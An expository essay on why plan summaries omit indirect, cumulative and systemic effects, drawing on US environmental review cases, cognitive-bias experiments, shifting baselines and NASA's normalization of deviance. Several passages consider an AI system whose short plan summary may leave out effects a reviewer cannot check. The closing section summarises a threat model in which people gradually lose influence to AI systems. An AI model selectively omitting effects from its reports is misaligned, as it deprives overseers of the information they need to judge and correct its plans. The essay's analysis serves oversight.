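# Diffuse, cumulative and systemic effects that plan summaries omit

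## What plan summaries report and which effects they leave out

A plan summary is a short account of a plan and its expected effects, which someone uses to decide whether to approve the plan. Examples include the executive summary of an environmental review and the page or two that an AI system shows a user before starting a long task. The planner (the person, body or AI system that draws up the plan) usually supplies the summary, and the reviewer, who has to judge the plan, often reads little else. Summaries tend to report effects that are direct, local and near-term. They tend to omit changes caused by people's reactions to the plan, harms spread too thinly for any one person to notice, damage that is apparent only when neighbouring projects are counted too, and slow shifts in a market or an institution. Some of these omitted effects are trivial, but others outweigh all the effects that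 the summary reports.

The United States has an unusually long public record of such omissions. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires a federal agency to prepare a "detailed statement", known as an environmental impact statement, before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Under section 102 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects of the action, the harms the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives, the relation between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. (Congress added the words "reasonably foreseeable" in 2023, and US environmental review became narrower again in 2025 and 2026.) The Act does not dictate the decision, and Legal Planet's *NEPA as an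 environmental back-stop* notes that an agency that has done its analysis can proceed as it wishes. Five decades of these reviews have left a written record that few other kinds of planning can match. Planners had to write down their predictions before they built anything, other agencies and the public responded in writing, and when opponents sued, judges heard evidence on who had known what.

### Why people decide from summaries

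Officials rely on summaries mostly because the full documents are so long. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, counted the pages of 656 final environmental impact statements, most of them from a public database, for *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). The average statement ran to 661 pages, with another 1,042 pages of appendices. A few very long documents raise those averages, but the medians are still 447 and 423 pages. The Council's regulations at the time normally limited the summary to 15 pages, which is less than 1% of the average statement and its appendices.

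People who worked inside the system describe this habit. In *Toward a Better NEPA Process for Decisionmakers*, Boling (2009), writing as a recent general counsel of the Council, says that most decision-makers find a long statement daunting, and that a statement that does reach them tends to arrive as excerpts their staff have cut, pasted and digested. In *Guidance Related to the Summary and Abstract of an EIS*, written for the US fisheries service, Canter (2008) warns that the summary may be the only part that even the specialists in federal agencies read. Neither counted readers, so these are practitioners' judgments, but they are plausible given that a package can run to 1,700 pages.

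An official in this position has some protection. She can request the rest of the document, and rival agencies, opponents' lawyers and perhaps a local newspaper have already examined it.

A person who approves a plan written by an AI system may have none of that. Suppose a port director asks such a system for an expansion plan and receives a two-page summary with several thousand pages of traffic models, contracts and dredging schedules. She can open the files, but if the system knows more than she does about sediment and shipping, she cannot tell a sound model from a poor one. No other agency has sent in comments. Nearly everything she knows about the plan comes from what the system chose to put in the summary.

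The rules for writing summaries do little to ensure that they cover indirect or cumulative effects. The Council's regulations called for the major conclusions, the areas of controversy and the issues still to be resolved. A harm spread so thinly that nobody complains about it would not appear among the areas of controversy. Canter reprints five checklists for the contents of a summary, from three federal agencies, the state of California and a training company. None of the five mentions indirect or cumulative effects by name, and only the Federal Highway Administration's includes other public bodies' projects in the same area. Canter also cites the Department of Energy's rule that a summary must not introduce anything absent from the full statement. The rule is a sensible guard on accuracy, but it prevents a summary from adding indirect or cumulative effects that the full statement missed.

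### The kinds of effect

In a hypothetical example, a port authority on a shallow bay wants to dredge a deeper channel and build two berths so that larger container ships can use the port.

A direct effect is a change the plan causes without any other person or process reacting in between. Here, the dredgers tear up 40 hectares of eelgrass, a seagrass where young fish shelter.

An indirect effect is a change caused by a direct effect or by another indirect effect. When the new berths bring in more containers and warehouse companies respond by buying farmland beside the motorway, the purchases are a second-order effect. When the warehouse workers then bid up rents in the next town, the rise in rents is a third-order effect. The White House Council's handbook, *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, uses a slightly different definition and counts as indirect any effect that comes later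 in time or farther away. An intervening reaction is a better dividing line because it makes the effect hard to predict, though distance and delay often accompany it.

A cumulative effect is the combined result of the plan and other past, present and expected actions on the same thing. Say the bay once had 1,000 hectares of eelgrass. A refinery and a marina have already destroyed 500, and a ferry terminal with planning permission will take 80 more. The port would take only 40, but that would reduce the remaining eelgrass from 420 hectares to 380, which is too little if the fish need 400 to keep their numbers up.

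A diffuse harm is small for each person but affects very many people. The extra lorries delay each of 600,000 commuters by 40 seconds a day. Hardly anyone would write to the port authority about so short a delay, but the total is about 6,700 hours a day.

A systemic effect is a change in the way a whole market, institution, ecosystem or other system works. For example, shipping lines might switch to an enlarged port and stop calling at two smaller harbours up the coast, whose pilots and crane crews gradually leave. Importers across the region would then depend on a single port, and a strike there would halt trade that could once have gone through the smaller harbours.

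These terms overlap, since one effect can be small per person, result from other people's reactions and add to an existing problem. The commuters' delay is both indirect and diffuse. A summary of this plan would almost certainly mention the cargo, the construction jobs and the 40 hectares, but probably nothing else. The American record offers some evidence for this. Most federal projects never get a full impact statement. The White House handbook, which dates from the 1990s, gives 450 full statements and 45,000 shorter environmental assessments as the figures for a typical year. It also cites a check of 89 such assessments from the first half of 1992, in which only 35 mentioned cumulative effects and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. These figures are old and the sample is small, but Legal Planet more recently reached a similar conclusion. It found that agencies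 have probably done better with indirect effects than with cumulative ones, where the analysis has in general been "inadequate". In these cases, the effects were already missing from the analysis that a summary would draw on.

### Three reasons for an absence

A summary can omit an effect because the planner did not foresee it, because the planner foresaw it and left it out, or because the full plan reports it but whoever wrote the summary cut it. A reviewer cannot tell which happened from the summary alone, and a response that works in one case can be useless in the others.

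New York State wanted to build a highway called Westway partly on landfill in the Hudson River. In 1973 the project's consultants surveyed the water between Manhattan's old piers and found almost no fish. The final impact statement of January 1977 therefore described the area as "biologically impoverished", and an attached report used the phrase "biological wasteland". But young striped bass gather there in winter. The consultants had sampled at the wrong time of year and used faulty techniques, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1983).

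Asking the planners to disclose more in 1977 would not have revealed the bass, because nobody had counted them. Under pressure from the Environmental Protection Agency, the state had an engineering firm sample the water for thirteen months from April 1979, and by the end of that year the firm had found significant numbers of fish. The planners were at fault even before the survey. The federal fisheries service had told them that their draft lacked the information for a valid assessment, and the trial judge held that they knew, or should have known, that they had no basis for what they wrote. They had treated a poor search as proof that there was nothing to find. A reviewer can catch this error fairly easily by asking how and when the planner looked.

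Once the new figures came in, the project's managers knew about the fish. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to decide on the landfill permit, asked for the data in late 1979 and early 1980, but the managers refused, saying the Corps might then have to release them to the public. In June 1980 they handed over a progress report that stopped at November 1979, although the fish had been most abundant from October to April. The Corps received the fuller study that September and approved the permit anyway, without a corrected impact statement. A court with power over everyone involved finally corrected this. The trial judge voided the permit, stopped work in the river, and ordered a supplementary statement on fisheries, an independent evaluation of the data and proper record-keeping. The appeal judges upheld all of that but reversed his appointment of a special master to supervise the agencies.

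A plan to fly civilian cargo from Rickenbacker, an air base in Ohio, is the closest case to an effect being lost in a summary. The executive summary for the Air Force's decision-maker reported that night flights would wake 800 people in the village of Groveport in summer, on one and a half days a week. In *Davison v. Department of Defense* (1982), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio pointed out that the percentages behind this figure applied to each overflight, and that up to 31 planes might land between midnight and 2 a.m. If 31 landings each woke 800 people, there would be 24,800 awakenings in two hours, or about eight for each of the roughly 3,200 villagers.

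Although the material for a better figure was scattered through the body of the statement, the judge needed four days of testimony to piece it together and still called his inferences "tortured". Canter cites Rickenbacker as the one relevant ruling on summaries, but it is an imperfect example because the judge's main complaint concerned the sleep section of the full statement. That section never made clear that regular late-night flying would be new to the area, a detail he found "buried under mountains of less relevant data". He also found that the statement's preparers had acted in good faith.

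If the full plan includes an effect that the summary omits, someone can find the omission by checking the summary against the plan line by line and confirming what each number counts (people per night or people per plane, for example). Canter blames bad summaries on outsiders who do not know the material, last-minute drafting and pasted paragraphs, and recommends that members of the project team write the first draft. That should reduce accidental omissions, but it does not prevent deliberate ones, because the project team still chooses what to include. A reviewer who suspects concealment needs an outsider with access to the working files.

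### Why foresight fails, and what it misses

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of failed foresight in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Shu (2026), in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions*, reduces it to four causes: ignorance, error, immediate interest and self-defeating prediction. Merton also lists basic values. Ignorance includes the ordinary case in which the planner could obtain the facts but doesn't have time. Error often means assuming that what worked last time will work again. Immediate interest means wanting the intended result so badly that one never considers other effects. This fits the Westway managers in 1977, though it is hard to class as either failing to foresee an effect or leaving it out. Basic values lead to unanticipated effects when people act from duty without weighing the results. Merton's example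 was the Protestant ethic of work and thrift, which produced the wealth that later undermined it. A prediction defeats itself when people hear it and change what they do. For example, if the port authority forecasts a traffic jam, hauliers may move to rail, which may prevent the jam.

Merton noted that unforeseen consequences need not be unwelcome. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had allowed for this in July 1850, in a pamphlet that Econlib publishes in English as *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. He argued that an act has a series of effects and that people see only the first. In his best-known example, a boy breaks a window and the owner pays a glazier six francs. Onlookers see the glazier's gain and conclude that breakages are good for trade, but they overlook the shoemaker who would otherwise have had the money.

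In Bastiat's next example, the unseen effect is a gain instead of a loss. A legislator proposes to discharge 100,000 soldiers whom the country does not need, saving taxpayers 100 million francs, and critics object that the men will flood the labour market. Bastiat replied that the 100 million francs go back to the taxpayers, who can now hire the men to do something useful. He assumed that taxpayers would spend the money and that the soldiers would find the new jobs, which is a large assumption in a slump. He also claimed that a pleasant first effect almost always has disastrous later ones, and vice versa, but he supported this only with examples.

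The distinction holds despite both objections, and it means a reviewer should look for missing benefits as well as missing harms. The port expansion may take lorries off the roads to a more distant harbour, and a summary can omit that as easily as it omits the effect on rents. A reviewer who looks only for missing harms will end up rejecting good plans. Congress partly addressed this in 2023, when it required impact statements to analyse the environmental harm of doing nothing.

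Before checking a plan, it helps a reviewer to know why competent writers and careful readers miss these effects. The reviewer then sets the baseline (the state of affairs the plan is measured against), adds the effects of other projects, counts the small harms and works out who gains and who loses. Next, the reviewer considers how people will change their behaviour in response and how the plan will interact with other plans, including those of AI systems. Local knowledge and systematic methods for listing consequences can then reveal effects that the earlier checks missed.

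## Why writers and reviewers miss indirect, small and slow effects

Both the writer and the reader of a summary can miss an effect. The writer's first difficulty is limited space. The old federal rules normally allowed 15 pages, and the user of an AI system may expect two, so the writer has to choose which effects to include.

Effects with firm numbers usually get more attention. In the port example, a surveyor can measure the eelgrass beds and report that dredging will destroy 40 hectares. The rise in rents in the next town depends on how many warehouses open, where the workers choose to live and how fast builders respond, and an honest estimate might run from nothing to 10%. That range looks like guesswork beside a firm figure, so the writer mentions the effect vaguely or leaves it out. Analysts also tend to round small harms down to zero. A traffic engineer who treats any delay under a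 minute as negligible will record no effect on the 600,000 commuters, and no single commuter's story would move a reader as much as a named victim's.

Departments also tend to study only what they have the power to change. A port authority doesn't build houses, so it has little reason to employ anyone who understands rents. US law partly supports this practice. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a truck-safety agency need not analyse the pollution from Mexican trucks entering the country, because it had no power to keep out trucks that met its rules. That is reasonable for the agency, but if every agency reasons this way, some effects won't appear in any report.

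Proponents also have an interest in getting their projects approved. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the forecast and final costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. Honest forecasters should err in both directions and improve with practice, but these errors were mostly underestimates and had not shrunk in 70 years, so the researchers concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to win approval. However, overruns could also occur if every forecaster was honest, because a government that picks the projects that look cheapest will tend to pick those whose costs were underestimated by chance.

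Cost is about the easiest effect of a plan to audit, because the bills eventually arrive. If a proponent's summary omits the decline of two harbours up the coast, people are much less likely to trace that decline back to the summary.

### What readers fail to notice

The classic test of whether readers spot gaps used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches, and those who saw the full tree put about 8 under "all other problems".

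Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Breakdowns from those causes belonged under "all other problems", so that figure should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. People had spread most of the missing breakdowns over the branches that remained. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

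A port summary with headings only for cargo, jobs and eelgrass leaves out other effects, but its reader will probably assume that the headings cover nearly everything.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found a similar error among managers judging a problem in their own trade. Asking them to think of more causes reduced the error, although short-term causes came to mind first. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three explanations: people might fail to think of causes they cannot see, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The results suggested that failure to think of the causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes adds to it. Telling reviewers to be suspicious therefore won't help much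 if they can't think of the missing effect.

Even when readers think of an indirect effect, they may assume it is too weak to matter. White (1999), in *The dissipation effect*, asked people how a disturbance to one part of a food web would change the populations of other species. They tended to judge that the change would weaken as it spread. Showing them a diagram of the web or asking about ten years instead of one made no difference. The tendency depended on the structure of the web, not on the number of links between the disturbance and the species. In three other experiments, White ruled out lower confidence about distant effects as the explanation.

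Assuming that an effect fades as it passes along a causal chain is a reasonable default, since any link may fail and the effect may scatter through a network. The assumption is wrong when effects collect in one place or push something past a threshold. For example, the fish in the port's bay need 400 hectares of eelgrass, and losing 40 hectares would leave less than that. A reader who expects the loss to fade out along the food chain would miss the collapse of the fishery.

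Writers and reviewers can miss slow effects because people often misunderstand accumulation. Suppose a bay receives 10 tonnes of a toxic metal a year and the tides flush out 5. A plan that cuts the inflow to 7 tonnes is an improvement, but the metal in the bay still increases by 2 tonnes every year. The amount in the bay is a stock, and the inflow and outflow are flows. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, gave people a graph of shoppers entering and leaving a store each minute. Nearly everyone could identify when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. Many assumed that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows, so they thought the store was fullest when the most people were entering. In their experiments, neither trouble with graphs nor lack of motivation explained the mistake.

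*Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017) describes the same error in an earlier climate task by Sterman and Booth Sweeney. People had to sketch an emissions path that would stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide, but they kept drawing emissions above the rate at which forests and oceans remove the gas.

Explaining the mechanism to readers sometimes helps. In an experiment by Sewell and colleagues, participants set yearly growth targets for a simulated economy, aiming to double its size. Growth produced emissions, and the resulting warming later slowed growth. Participants who had learned how these were connected came close to the best possible strategy and avoided dangerous warming, and the benefit lasted for more than 200 decisions.

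Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, got a much weaker result. She gave 47 people with no experience of trimming horses' hooves five hoof problems, each with six possible treatments to rate from −5 to 5. One problem was thrush, a bacterial infection. Disinfecting the hoof removes the symptom for a few days, while trimming the overgrowth that lets bacteria in removes the cause. Some treatments acted earlier in the causal chain, on a different part of the hoof. For each problem, participants could consult causal diagrams. The simplest only named the treatment, and the fullest showed each step of how it worked, along with other influences. The fullest diagrams made people slightly less sceptical of the indirect treatments, but they still preferred to treat symptoms.

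Sewell's participants experienced the results of their choices over hundreds of rounds, while Müller's rated each treatment without seeing the outcome, which may explain some of the difference. Müller also cites earlier experiments in which people chose to act on root causes, so the preference for quick fixes is not universal. She abandoned a companion experiment because more than half of the participants didn't open the information about what each part of the hoof does, although they had been instructed to. Reviewers may likewise not read about an indirect effect if it is in an appendix.

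### Voting for the worse game

Unlike these experiments, *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) asked people whether to approve a policy. The researchers chose a policy simple enough that one answer is plainly better. Equilibrium effects are the changes that follow once everyone has adjusted to a new rule.

Two players each decide, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. In the original game, a Prisoners' Dilemma, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 5 points each when they could have had 9. The proposed policy taxes cooperation by 1 point and defection by 4. Every outcome now gives both players fewer points, but cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting whatever the other player does.

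| Choices | Your points in the original game | Your points with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

If both players follow their incentives, the tax raises each player's score from 5 to 8. Before anyone changes their behaviour, the tax cuts your score from 5 to 1. Your switch to cooperating then raises it to 2, and the other player's switch raises it to 8. A voter who overlooks only the other player's switch will see a loss of 3 points and reject the tax.

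For a voter who would defect in the original game and cooperate under the tax, the expected gain is

gain = −3 + 6*d*

where *d* is the rise she expects in the share of other players who cooperate. She should support the tax if she expects that share to rise by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers recruited 768 students from Berkeley and Brown. In most versions of the experiment, the students played five rounds of the original game, each against a different person, and then voted on which game to play for the next five. In a control version, where a computer picked the game at random, 92% of choices were cooperative with the tax and 16% without it, so the real value of *d* was 76 points, well over the 50 needed. In the versions with a vote, 53.6% of voters chose the game without the tax, even though students who ended up with the tax averaged 7.74 points a round and those without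 it averaged 5.90.

In one version, the students began with the better game, and the instructions described the difference between the games as a subsidy. Exactly half still voted to leave the better game, so neither habit nor dislike of the word "tax" explains such votes.

Their beliefs about other people explain it better. After voting, students estimated how often others would cooperate in each game, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. In the versions that started with the original game, students expected the tax to raise cooperation by 35 points on average, less than half the true figure. Those who expected a smaller rise were more likely to have voted for the worse game. That correlation alone proves little, because people might adopt a belief after voting to justify their vote.

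Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 192 students. They fixed each student's own moves and replaced the opponent with a computer that copied the behaviour of past players. By random assignment, half the students saw past groups in which cooperation was 50% in both games, and the other half saw groups in which it was 17% in the original game and 83% under the tax. About 76% of the first half voted for the original game, compared with about 42% of the second. Chance alone decided who saw which figures, so the figures must have caused the difference. (The first half were not necessarily being careless, since their figures did make the tax look like a bad deal. The experiment was a test of whether beliefs about others drive votes, and they do.)

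Experience helped somewhat. Support for the worse game fell from 51% to 28% when students voted again before each of the last five rounds. Most of the students who still chose it had by then played under the tax, and over 70% of that group had already seen enough cooperation to justify voting for the tax.

The same mistake that made voters reject the tax can make them approve a policy whose indirect harm outweighs its direct benefit. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest road-widening as an example, if voters count the extra lanes but forget the extra drivers. Many voters in this experiment barely allowed for such reactions, though how well anyone can forecast them is a separate question.

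Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, looked for a way to avoid the error without correcting anyone's beliefs. They ran the experiment in neutral wording with 1,104 participants in Valencia. When the proposed reform was the same tax, 72.5% voted for the original game, a larger majority than in the American study.

For a second group, the researchers kept the tax and added a prize of 5 points, taken from the defector, for anyone who cooperated while the other player defected. A lone cooperator now got 7 points instead of 2, which was more than the 5 that two defectors earned in the original game. Someone who expected everybody else to keep defecting therefore had a selfish reason to support the reform. Support for the original game fell to 58.3%. For a third group, they removed the tax and raised the prize to 8 points, and support fell to 30%. Because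 the tax and the prize changed together, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Once everyone cooperates, nobody collects the prize. Some countries use a similar incentive for organ donation, where registered donors move up the waiting list if they need an organ.

This remedy helps a proposer who already knows that the reform is good, but not a reviewer who is trying to find out whether a plan is good. A proponent could presumably use a similar prize to win support for a bad one. The belief data are more useful to a reviewer. Nearly two-thirds of the people who voted for the original game both underestimated cooperation under the reform and overestimated it under the original rules, which they had just played for five rounds. People can misjudge what will happen without a plan as well as what will happen with it.

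### How far this applies to professional reviewers

Most of these participants were students or other laypeople with little at stake. A professional reviewer has weeks instead of minutes, can ask colleagues, and in American environmental review can read objections from the project's opponents. The 53.6% and 72.5% figures are therefore not estimates of how often officials approve the wrong plan.

The errors shrink with knowledge but don't disappear. The mechanics and the managers knew their subjects and still made the fault-tree error. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate when branches were missing, but they too failed to adjust completely. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that their results may understate the problem, because they tested students from elite universities on a very simple choice. That seems fair for ordinary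 voters but is less convincing for officials, who have help that the students lacked.

The main thing professionals lack is quick feedback. The students who voted repeatedly saw each result within minutes. An official who approves a port may wait fifteen years to learn how it affected the neighbouring harbours, and by then she has probably changed jobs. A person working alone who approves an AI system's plan from two pages on a screen is in much the same position as the people in the laboratory.

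To check for omissions, a reviewer can list the plan's likely effects before she opens the summary, because its headings will influence which effects she thinks of. She could probably write down lorries, warehouses and the rival harbours knowing only that the port wants a deeper channel and two more berths. Short-term effects come to mind first, so she should go through the list a second time and ask only about the next ten or twenty years. Beside each direct effect she can note who is likely to react to it and whether it will build up from year to year.

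Then she reads the summary and marks each item on her list that it leaves out. Her list will have gaps too, and some of the omitted items will turn out not to matter. But each one gives her something specific to ask the planner about, including how and when anyone checked for it.

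## Choosing a baseline that makes slow change visible

An effect on the reviewer's list can look large or small depending on the baseline she measures it against. A planner can use today's conditions, conditions at a fixed date in the past, or the future expected without the plan. In the port example, the effect on the eelgrass looks different against each baseline.

| Baseline | Eelgrass in the baseline | Eelgrass with the port | Change |
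|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 ha | 460 ha | −8% |
| Before the refinery | 1,000 ha | 380 ha | −62% |
| The future without the port | 420 ha | 380 ha | −10% |

All three figures are correct. The row for today leaves out the ferry terminal's 80 hectares because the terminal doesn't exist yet. Measuring from today also leaves out the 500 hectares already lost. A baseline from before the refinery shows the state of the bay but not who damaged it, since the port would account for only 40 of the 620 hectares lost.

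Reviewers need to compare the plan with the future without it, because this isolates what the plan itself would cause. But the comparison depends on a forecast, usually the planner's own, and a pessimistic forecast makes the plan look better. Suppose the planner predicts that murky water will cut the eelgrass to 300 hectares by 2045 without the plan, and proposes a sewage works that would leave 350. The summary can report a gain of 50 hectares although the bay will have 150 fewer than today. If the forecast is right, the plan does help, but a reader who sees only the gain won't learn that the bay is losing eelgrass.

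Today's state is the worst baseline for showing slow change because it shifts a little every year. It is also the easiest to use, since anyone can measure it.

### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem among experts in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. Scientists then underestimate the total loss and set recovery targets too low. Pauly's evidence was anecdotal. A colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, had complained about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his nets.

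Field surveys have since found the pattern in many places. In Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years, old fishers named five times as many once-abundant, now depleted species as young fishers did. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, which contained 77 measures of how people of different ages saw environmental change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of them and younger people in 9, while 13 were unclear. The review counted only the direction of each difference, so it doesn't measure how large the shift is. None of the studies followed the same people over time, and older people may misremember the past as better than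 it was. Soga and Gaston think false memories are unlikely to explain much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating.

About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others in similar trades, and few came from officials. That makes the finding hard to apply to reviewers, and the best evidence on professionals points against it. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England. Experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought six species were, had once been or ought to be. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that the effects would hardly matter in practice even if a larger study detected them. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), by Jones, Turvey and colleagues,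 had found shifting baselines among the British public. One plausible reason for the difference is that bird professionals have decades of published counts and don't have to rely on memory. If so, written records protect reviewers from shifting baselines better than long experience does.

### How fast people get used to a change

A baseline can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States. They counted tweets about weather by county and week, and compared each week's temperature with the local average for 1981–1990. Unusual cold in a cold season made people tweet more about the weather, but this effect disappeared after about five years of such cold. The data were consistent with people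 judging what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four. Unusual heat in hot, humid places seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

People might have stopped mentioning the weather because they had adapted to it. To check, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made the mood more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people still suffered from the weather even though they had stopped mentioning it.

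Some simple arithmetic shows why a moving baseline hides a steady trend. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees a year and people compare it with conditions *L* years old, then

perceived change = *r* × *L*

If temperatures rise 0.05 °C a year and people's baseline lags four years behind, they perceive a change of only 0.2 °C, even after eighty years, when the total rise has reached 4 °C. Moore and colleagues got a similar result from 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. American temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 baseline but stayed barely above the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they were cooler than people would expect. The study covers only average temperatures, and floods or wildfires may well stay remarkable for longer. An annual report that compares each year with the one before has the same flaw, with a lag of one year.

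How a planner displays the data can offset some of this. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about a fictional town with a tradition of skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph with an equally strong trend that showed only whether the lake froze each winter. According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the lake group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and the temperature group at 6.6. The gap was similar with records from real lakes.

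A frozen lake is easier to picture than a mean temperature, and people may care more about skating, which could explain part of the difference. A further experiment suggested another explanation. Of those who saw yes-or-no data, 73% said the graph showed a point at which the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues call this sudden shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. A reviewer can therefore use yes-or-no data to notice a trend, such as whether a river stayed clean enough to swim in during each of the last thirty years, but should check the continuous figures before deciding how abrupt the change was.

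### How small departures become normal

Even a written standard fails if people keep adjusting it. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch these rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held in laboratory tests.

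When a shuttle flight in February 1984 came back with two eroded O-rings, officials used those figures to clear the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The original standard had been no erosion, and the margin was now five thousandths of an inch. In January 1985, soot got past one O-ring and heat reached the backup ring behind it. Shuttle flights continued for another year, until a joint failed on Challenger on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard.

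In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains this as the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards. If the first decision to tolerate a problem leads to no visible failure, it becomes the precedent for the next. Engineers then compare new damage with the damage they accepted last time instead of with the original design. A flight with a damaged ring was often followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced the engineers they had fixed the problem.

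Before every launch, NASA held a four-tier review that was adversarial and open to all, yet the reviewers still approved each step. They depended on the project engineers for information and analysis, much as the port director depends on the AI system that wrote her plan.

The Commission put more of the blame on individuals and found that NASA had minimised the joint problems in management briefings. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings but disagreed about how dangerous they were. Her account fits later events better. After 1986 NASA replaced the managers responsible and hired more safety staff, but budget cuts later removed many of them, and a run of safe flights made the cuts look reasonable. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after foam struck its wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept it, as it had the O-ring problems.

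Both cases are well known because they ended in disaster, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and most destroyed nothing. A small departure from the original design is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a growing total departure is a good reason for someone outside the project to repeat the analysis.

### Institutional change that nobody decides on

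NASA officials signed a paper each time, but institutions can also change a great deal without anyone signing anything. In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker wrote about American social programmes that had survived two decades of attempts to cut them. The programmes protected people from a shrinking share of the risks they faced, because jobs had become less secure and employers were dropping health insurance. Scholars who compared the laws missed this and concluded that little had changed. Hacker called the process drift, in which rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them does. For example, Congress left the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009, and by 2024 inflation had removed nearly a third of its value.

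Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) describes drift alongside other forms of gradual change, including layering and conversion. In layering, people add a new arrangement beside an old one, and the new one slowly takes over. A port might keep its customs inspections but add a fast lane for trusted shippers that ten years later carries most of the cargo. A reviewer who reads only the rules would miss this change, because the old inspection rules are all still there. In conversion, people turn an existing body or rule to a new purpose, as when a fund for restoring eelgrass starts paying for a visitor centre.

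It is easy to underestimate how much small yearly changes add up. Suppose an office checks 10,000 permits a year for fraud. Its budget stays flat but the permits get more complicated, so each year it checks 10% fewer than the year before. After *n* years it checks 10,000 × 0.9ⁿ permits.

| Year | Permits checked | Change on the previous year | Share of the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | – | 100% |
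| 1 | 9,000 | −1,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 7,290 | −810 | 73% |
| 7 | 4,783 | −531 | 48% |
| 10 | 3,487 | −387 | 35% |

After ten years about 65% of the checks are gone, although no annual report has shown a fall of more than 10%. The number of checks lost each year also shrinks, so a manager could truthfully report that the decline was slowing.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this kind of reasoning to AI and whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. When a firm or a ministry hands a task to an AI system that does it better or more cheaply, the step is easy to defend, and competitors who refuse to follow fall behind. But each step makes people a little less necessary, which weakens their bargaining power. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For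 example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile system.

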